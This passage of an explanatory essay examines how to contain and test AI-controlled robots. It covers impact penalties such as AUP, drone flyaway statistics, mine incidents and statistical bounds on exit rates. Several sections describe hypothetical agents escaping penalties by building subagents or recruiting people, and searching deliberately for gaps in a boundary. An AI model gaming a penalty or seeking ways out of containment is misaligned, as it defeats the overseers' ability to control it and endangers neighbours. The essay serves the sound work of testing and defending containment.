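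AUP's advantage was smaller in other tasks. It prevented only about a quarter of the side effects in a removal task, and in a crowded creation task it left 63% of them and earned less reward. In both, the simple penalty prevented more side effects but earned less reward than AUP. AUP was also sensitive to its settings. In an easier creation task, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the average reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving. Using eight auxiliary goals instead of one cut the reward to 0.2, which Turner and colleagues could not explain. An operator therefore can't assume that adding goals makes the robot safer.

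### When the agent builds another machine

AUP penalises a robot for changes in what the robot itself can do, so the penalty may not cover another machine. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong describes a grid-world agent that earns a reward at a blue button and is penalised if its ability to reach a red button changes. The agent can build a second machine, which he calls a subagent.

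With the stepwise baseline, the agent can avoid the penalty by programming the subagent to wait for two turns and then do whatever earns the most reward. During those two turns, the agent can reach the red button as easily as before, so it incurs no penalty. After that, the agent does nothing, which matches the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

Simulating both worlds forward with the agent idle closes part of this gap, because the subagent's later actions then show up when the agent builds it. In effect, the comparison becomes one with a world in which the agent never built anything. What happens next depends on the measure:

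| What the penalty covers | Never-acted baseline | Stepwise baseline, without simulating ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world, such as the level of a well | A subagent doesn't help | A subagent escapes the penalty |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities, as in relative reachability | A subagent doesn't help | A subagent escapes the penalty |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities, as in AUP | A subagent mostly escapes the penalty | A subagent escapes the penalty |

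Suppose a yard robot loses reward if it becomes better able to open the gate. It builds a machine that stands beside the gate and could open it at once, but ignores the robot's orders. The robot itself is no better able to open the gate than before, so it incurs no penalty. If the machine opened the gate, that would change what the robot can achieve and trigger the penalty. The limit has therefore weakened from "don't become able to open the gate" to "don't open it".

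A penalty on losses is harder to escape this way. If the robot gave its own wheels to the new machine, it would lose abilities and incur a penalty. But Naiff and Goel note that a powerful agent can do a great deal of harm without losing any of its options. A robot with a large pump and a tanker could empty the neighbour's well and still be able to refill it.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader concludes that the penalty has a loophole because it doesn't distinguish between people and subagents, and expects robust measures will need to encode details of the particular environment. Another replies that simple measures already work in complex environments and that deciding who is responsible is a "red herring". Results in SafeLife partly support the reply, but Turner and colleagues didn't test whether an agent would build a helper to get round the penalty. Armstrong's case is also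 theoretical. He accepts that more auxiliary goals would put more constraints on the subagent, but expects a capable agent to find a way to satisfy them.

A robot may not need to build anything, because, as Naiff and Goel point out, an agent could persuade a person to act for it. The operator of the yard would therefore do better to penalise measured changes outside the fence, compared with what would have happened if the robots had stayed idle all shift. A fall in the neighbour's well then counts whether a robot, a machine it built or a passer-by it paid did the pumping. The operator can estimate how far the well would have fallen anyway from a similar well too far away for the pumping to affect it. If the distant well falls 20 cm in a dry month and the neighbour's falls 50 cm, something local probably caused the other 30 cm.

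### Large changes that do no harm

A measure of change doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting μ doesn't help, because the AI either keeps making the toxic waste or stops production. The penalty would also discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it could do so for free.

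Measuring effects in the wrong units can also make a penalty badly wrong. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. A penalty based on displaced mass would be far larger for this than for killing every human.

The designer therefore has to say which changes matter, which brings back much of the work the penalty was meant to save. Naiff and Goel think this is still easier than specifying human values in full. People who disagree about whether an action is good can often agree that its impact is large, and a cautious designer can treat an action as high-impact if anyone affected would. In the yard, that rule would protect a neighbour who depends on a well, but it could also let a single neighbour veto almost any noise.

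Chaotic surroundings cause a different problem, because tiny disturbances grow quickly and even an ordinary movement leads to a very different future. Every action therefore incurs a large penalty. Lindner and colleagues expect the agent either to do nothing or, with a lower μ, to cause real harm that the penalty doesn't distinguish from chance. An agent that predicts better is more affected, because it foresees more of these differences. They favour Armstrong and Levinstein's approach of comparing probabilities instead of single futures, but in 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned it into a working penalty.

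They also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask a person. A yard robot about to run the large pump could then report the expected drop in the well's water level and wait for approval. This makes the exact value of μ less important, though the robot still has to predict the drop.

### Side effects in recent robot research

Some work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the older structure but changes the comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and counts only negative changes. This avoids penalising improvements, but counting only losses led agents to disable the off switch in Turner and colleagues' test. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the rate of harm relative to a reference action. The designer can choose that action or take it from an existing policy, so a driverless car's reference could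 be staying in its lane instead of doing nothing.

Agents trained with penalties can still be too cautious. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome did not succeed at their task in any training run. It recommends keeping the outcome as the main source of reward, giving credit for following the rules, and starting from a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

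Robot researchers have also built tests of specific physical harms. *OopsieVerse* (2026) includes 32 simulated household tasks, such as pouring water near electronics and shelving fragile objects. Most have an easy solution that risks damage and a safer one that takes more care.

Robots often fail such tests. In one heating task from *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), the robot first had to choose a safe container. With GPT-4o planning its actions, it reached the heating goal in 48% of attempts and met the safety condition in 4%, but never did both in the same attempt. When policies trained by imitation had to remove a hazard first, for example by moving a power strip before watering, their rate of safe success was 20 to 59 percentage points lower than on the same tasks without the hazard.

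These benchmarks define harm in advance, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. A robot could also learn what counts as harm from examples. *Position* (2026) argues that models for scoring robots' behaviour need examples of bad behaviour as well as good. When the researchers gave one such model videos of failures with a penalty marked at each moment, its accuracy rose by about 10%, even on the hardest tasks. In one video, the robot seems to be doing well until it drops a wiper, and the model lowered its score sharply at that point only after it was given such examples. The analysis covers tabletop work, where a camera can record the mistake, but a camera in the yard would not show the neighbour's well running low.

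## Testing a claim that the agent is contained

An operator who says "the yard robots are contained" hasn't yet made a claim that anyone can test. A testable claim has to specify the machines, the region, the effects, the rate of exits and the kind of agent:

| Part of the claim | Example for the yard | What a vaguer claim could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Ten listed robots running software version 4.2, with their scoops and loads | A robot that has dropped off the list |
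| Region | The yard up to the fence, as surveyed on 1 December | A line that has moved on the map |
| Effects | No robot outside, less than 65 dB at the fence, no oily water beyond the drain | Harm that crosses the fence without a robot |
| Rate | Fewer than one exit per 1,000 operating hours, with 95% confidence | Regular exits in a fleet that works long hours |
| Agent | A fixed policy that earns nothing for debris outside | A later policy that gains by leaving |

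The operator also has to define what counts as an operating hour, because a robot that spends most of its day on the charger builds up hours without a violation while it isn't testing the boundary.

### How many clean hours it takes

If exits happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN). This chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3. N hours without an exit therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/N.

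Showing that the exit rate is below 10⁻³ per hour takes about 3,000 hours without an exit, and 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000. Ten robots working eight hours a day would need 38 days for the first and just over a year for the second. If one exit occurs in N total hours, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/N, so the 10⁻⁴ claim needs about 47,000 hours in total. An operator who restarts the clock after each exit and reports only the latest exit-free period will eventually appear to meet the target, even if the robot's true exit rate is above it.

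Missed exits also weaken the bound. If the cameras record only one crossing in five, the bound rises to 15/N, so after 3,000 hours with no recorded exits, we can conclude only that robots leave less than once every 200 hours.

The 3/N rule also assumes that each hour of testing is independent of the others. Ten robots running the same software across the same dry ground on the same day are closer to one test than to ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines reliability claims based on tests that may be related in this way. According to the paper, the software in driverless cars can't be expected ever to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The paper uses 10⁻⁸ failures per mile as a benchmark for the average human driver. Showing that rate by the 3/N rule would take 300 million miles without a failure.

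### What an update does to the evidence

The 3/N rule holds only while the robots, the site and the work stay the same. If the operator updates the software every month and restarts the count each time, ten robots will log about 2,400 hours between updates. The operator could never show a rate below 10⁻³ per hour.

Evidence from the old setting still counts in a new one, but for less than one might hope. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that keeps its software but goes from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor in its example starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. With those starting beliefs, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 clean summer ones.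 The benefit also levels off, because no amount of winter driving can remove the doubt about whether summer is worse. At the same rate, 3,000 clean hours in the old yard would count for about 360 in a new one.

A software update is harder to account for than a change of season. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies a similar method to new versions, but the assessor still needs some prior knowledge of how the failure rates before and after the change are related. For a retrained neural network, the assessor may have little basis for that knowledge. Waymo's cars drove into coned-off lanes three days after an update meant to reduce such entries. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) report in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* that mines with driverless trucks put considerable effort into testing updates, partly because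 manufacturers give them limited information about what has changed.

A staged return to work limits the risk while new evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for driverless cars called confidence bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation supports a slightly bolder prediction about the next. After an update, the yard's operator could run one robot behind the practice line 15 m inside the fence, then run all ten there, before letting them work up to the usual margin.

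### The dispute over drone flyaways

SORA's containment rules depend on an estimate of how often drones leave their operational volume. For low-robustness containment, version 2.5 assumes that this happens once per 1,000 flight hours and that the attempt to end the flight then fails 10% of the time, which gives one prolonged flyaway per 10,000 hours.

The Finnish transport regulator, Traficom, explains the figures by reasoning about failures rather than counting them. Its *Alternative Means of Compliance*, written about the previous version of SORA, assumes that up to ten types of failure can each cause an exit about once in 10,000 hours, which adds up to one exit in 1,000 hours. It then estimates that 90% of drones that go out of control come down within the ground risk buffer. The remaining 10% matches the earlier figure, but it describes the buffer rather than a termination system. EASA's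 *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes SORA's assumptions as "expected to be both credible and conservative".

The Dutch association of professional drone operators, DCRO, thinks SORA's figures are about a hundred times too pessimistic. *Probability of a UAS Flyaway* (Franken, Metz and Zuidhof, 2025) sets out its evidence. Thirty-seven members and four large foreign operators reported 1,411,183 flight hours and a single flyaway, which the paper defines as a loss of control that ends with the flight outside the operational volume. The paper gives the rate as 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but one flyaway in that many hours is 7.1 × 10⁻⁷, about half that. The manufacturer DJI supplied separate estimates of how often six of its commercial models or configurations leave the operational volume. These range from 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and average 1.75 × 10⁻⁵, compared with SORA's 10⁻³.

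Chance can't explain a gap this large. With one flyaway in 1.4 million hours, the 95% upper bound on the flyaway rate is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 30 times below SORA's figure. The hours are an estimate, because members recorded flights and DCRO assumed each lasted 20 minutes. If the true average were 10 minutes, the bound would only double.

The quality of the reports is a bigger worry. DCRO wants regulators to stop considering the ground risk in adjacent areas for professional operators, which would spare its members the cost of termination systems, probably thousands of dollars per drone according to DroneXL's *DCRO*. Similar statistics helped the association in 2016, when Dutch regulators cut the minimum distance from major highways from 150 m to 25 m. Franken and colleagues acknowledge the objection that operators and manufacturers have an interest in underreporting, and reply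 that nobody has better data.

Voluntary reporting can miss a company that lost a drone and chose not to take part, as well as events that nobody was asked to record. DCRO has no count of drones that left the operational volume and came back under control, although SORA's figure of one in 1,000 hours includes those cases. Only DJI's numbers are relevant to that figure, and the paper doesn't explain how DJI worked them out. It describes the basis for one of them as 5.4 million flight hours in one place and 5.4 million flights in another.

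Still, the operators' data would have to contain about 141 flyaways to match SORA's assumption, and it is hard to believe that all but one went unreported. DCRO is probably right that professional crews lose drones much less often than once in 10,000 hours. This doesn't show that SORA's limits are wrong, since a limit has to cover the worst drones it allows as well as the average ones. DCRO's claim that termination systems make flights less safe is weaker than the rest of its case, because the paper offers no failure data on those systems.

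Franken and colleagues report that every member had lost control of a drone many times, and they credit trained pilots with preventing these incidents from becoming flyaways. This is the most important detail for an AI agent, because the rarity of flyaways under trained pilots isn't evidence that they would be rare for an agent flying without one. The mandatory statistics that DCRO also requests, with common definitions across the EU, would help establish how often flyaways occur in both cases.

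### Deaths around industrial robots

In factories, people have often been hurt because they entered the robot's space. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths involving robots in a national register of workplace deaths. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 cases, and in 32 of the 41 it struck the person while moving under its own power. In 24 cases someone was maintaining the robot, often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

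A containment claim should cover people entering the robot's cell as well as the robot leaving it, because in most of these cases the robot never left. CDC (1985), reporting on an early American death, judged that the separation between workers and the robot was probably less effective at preventing deliberate entry than unintentional entry. Detection can also fail, since a scanner that reliably detects a standing adult may still miss a hand. The newer *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports, calls for guards and for collision avoidance that can detect individual extremities.

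Layne's figures don't give a risk per robot or per hour, because the register counts deaths but not exposure. His search relied on words such as "robot" in short descriptions, so it may have missed some cases.

### Driverless trucks in Western Australian mines

Driverless mine trucks are more like the yard robots, since they are heavy, mobile and confined to a mapped area. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 incident summaries that the state regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a human driver entered the path assigned to a driverless truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten incidents, trucks lost traction on wet roads. One truck braked hard, slid about 20 m and stopped 4 m outside its lane. After another slide, engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed.

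Rain caused two driverless trucks to collide at BHP's Jimblebar mine in 2019. The trucks were travelling at 27 km/h and 14 km/h, and no workers were nearby, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. According to the article, the state's code of practice gave no specific guidance on heavy rain beyond suspending operations in bad weather.

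In other incidents, the map did not match the ground. Someone incorrectly updated a driverless drill's boundary, and the drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. It stopped about 15 m from a manned drill, after workers had called the control room. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a truck that turned at an intersection that was in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The truck hit a water cart whose driver didn't know the truck's route, and the driver suffered minor injuries.

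Stopped trucks can also be dangerous. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two trucks that stopped after a communications trailer failed, and two operators who went to recover them by hand. The trucks had stopped only because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, but staff believed the trucks themselves had lost theirs. When somebody deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles, both trucks sounded their horns and drove off while the operators were trying to board.

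A large total distance is weak evidence about such rare combinations. *Not so autonomous* reports that after a wi-fi failure, a Fortescue truck reversed into a parked one, and the company pointed out that its trucks had safely travelled over 24.7 million km since 2012. Few of those kilometres can have involved a truck regaining its connection.

Whether driverless trucks are safer overall depends on the comparison. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied 998 incidents at one mine and found 866 incidents per million hours for driverless trucks and 968 for manual ones, a difference of about 11%. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a fall of more than 90% in the mine's overall incident rate during the four years in which it introduced driverless trucks. Both figures can be true, but the 11% compares the two kinds of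 truck directly, while other changes at the mine may have contributed to the 90% fall. The causes of incidents changed more than the rate did, shifting from drivers' awareness to the condition of the road.

A reporting rule in Western Australia addresses part of the problem with DCRO's data. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) says that a mine must report a breach of the designated area that results from a system malfunction. Like SORA's single-failure test, this wording may not cover a policy that leaves the area to gain reward, so the yard's operator should record every exit, whatever the cause.

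### A test sequence for the yard

The operator can run tests instead of waiting for exits to happen. The mining code's list of risks and Traficom's list of failure types suggest most of the following tests. For the driving tests, the tester uses the practice line and keeps people out of the yard.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that aim outside | Replaces the agent with a script that drives at the line at full speed, from many angles, with the scoop full and empty, on dry and wet ground | No part of the robot or its load crosses the line in 375 runs |
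| Lost position signal | Disconnects the satellite receiver as the robot approaches the line | The robot slows as its position error grows, stops inside and stays stopped until a person releases it |
| Conflicting position signals | Feeds the receiver, by cable, a false position that drifts by 3 cm a second | The robot stops before the error reaches 0.5 m, about 17 seconds later |
| Outdated map | Closes a strip of the yard but leaves one robot with yesterday's map | The robot detects the old version and doesn't start |
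| Failed brake | Disables the main brake and sends the robot towards the line | A second brake stops it inside |
| Unlisted machine | Takes a robot off the list and drives it across the line by remote control | A camera that doesn't use the list reports the crossing within a second |
| Noise and runoff | Sounds all ten beepers at once, then puts dye in the puddles and hoses down the yard | Less than 65 dB everywhere along the fence, and dyed water leaves only through the filtered drain |

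The 3/N rule gives the number of runs needed for the first test. Suppose the logs show that the robots together try to leave ten times a day, which is once every eight operating hours. To keep exits below one in 1,000 operating hours, the enforcement layer may fail on at most 0.8% of attempts, so the test needs 3/0.008, or 375, runs. At a minute each, these take a little over six hours, compared with 3,000 operating hours of waiting for the robots to make their own attempts. The shorter test can replace the wait only if the scripted approaches resemble the robots' actual attempts.

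Some of these tests would probably fail at first. The 4.4 m margin is too short for wet ground, so the operator would have to lower the speed limit in rain. Ten beepers sounding together 30 m from the fence would exceed the noise limit.

The brake test can itself let a robot out, because a robot with no working brake would coast about 19 m past the practice line from 3 m/s, and the fence is only 15 m beyond that line. The tester should start at 2 m/s, from which the robot would coast about 8 m past the line, and put up a temporary barrier before testing at higher speeds. The pass criterion adapts the single-failure rule for drones in the CAA's *UK means of compliance with SC Light-UAS medium risk 01 UAS.2511 containment*. Since the yard has no ground risk buffer, the robot has to stop at the line.

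The restart condition in the second test comes from the near miss with the two mine trucks. While the robot is stopped, the tester should reconnect the receiver and switch off nearby machines to see whether either action makes it move. Before the driving tests, a surveyor should check the fence against the map, because a robot can pass them all while staying inside a fence that is in the wrong place.

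The Department of Mines and Petroleum wants operators to be able to trace each test to a system version and to test again after upgrades and system changes. For the yard, this means repeating at least the driving tests after every software update, which is practical if the whole sequence takes a few days.

### Random faults and a search for gaps

Suppose the enforcement layer has a flaw that appears only when the ground is wet, the scoop is full and the robot approaches the corner behind the metal shed. If each condition holds on 1% of trips, independently of the others, the robots will get out about once in a million trips. Testing for 3,000 hours or running 375 scripted trials would probably not reveal the flaw.

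A robot that has learned to earn reward outside can fill its scoop and drive to that corner, so it only has to wait for rain. Its chance of getting out is then one in 100 trips, ten thousand times the rate from random faults. The flaw is the same, and the earlier results were correct for the robots tested. But the 3/N rule assumes that future trips will be like past ones, which isn't true when an agent chooses its trips to look for gaps.

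The mine and drone records have the same limit. They contain slides, lost signals and human mistakes, and nothing suggests that any of those machines was trying to get out. The CDC's judgement about deliberate entry is the nearest comparison, but it concerns a person getting in.

The operator would get more useful evidence from a deliberate search for ways past the boundary. It could train a separate agent in a simulator with a large reward for leaving and no penalty, then try that agent's best routes on the real robots at the practice line. It could also pay people who didn't design the boundary for each gap they find. If the search finds nothing, that is evidence only that searchers of similar ability, given similar time, would also fail, so the operator should repeat it whenever the robots get a more capable model. The simulated search also can't find gaps caused by effects that nobody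 has measured and built into the simulator, such as signals reflecting off the shed.

Some evidence of containment holds whatever policy the agent follows. A load test can show that a fence panel withstands the 18,000 N impact of a robot at full speed, and an audit can show that no robot's account can write to the map server. Each result rules out only one escape route. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains how strong prior confidence can reduce the failure-free operation an assessor needs to see to a feasible amount. But confidence based on evidence about random faults shouldn't count towards a claim about an agent that searches for gaps.

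The log of blocked commands can give an early warning. If the gate takes up 5 m of the yard's 320 m perimeter and the enforcement layer blocks 40 evenly spread attempts to leave, fewer than one should be at the gate. Thirty at the gate would be a reason to stop the robots and investigate, even though none got out. The explanation may be innocent, such as a heap of debris beside the gate, and the operator can check by moving the heap.

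The operator can then publish both a rate for random faults, such as fewer than one exit per 1,000 hours, and a description of the search for ways out. The description covers who or what tried to get out, with which software version, for how long, and what it found. Nobody can convert that description into exits per hour without knowing how often the robots will try to get out and how good they will be at it.
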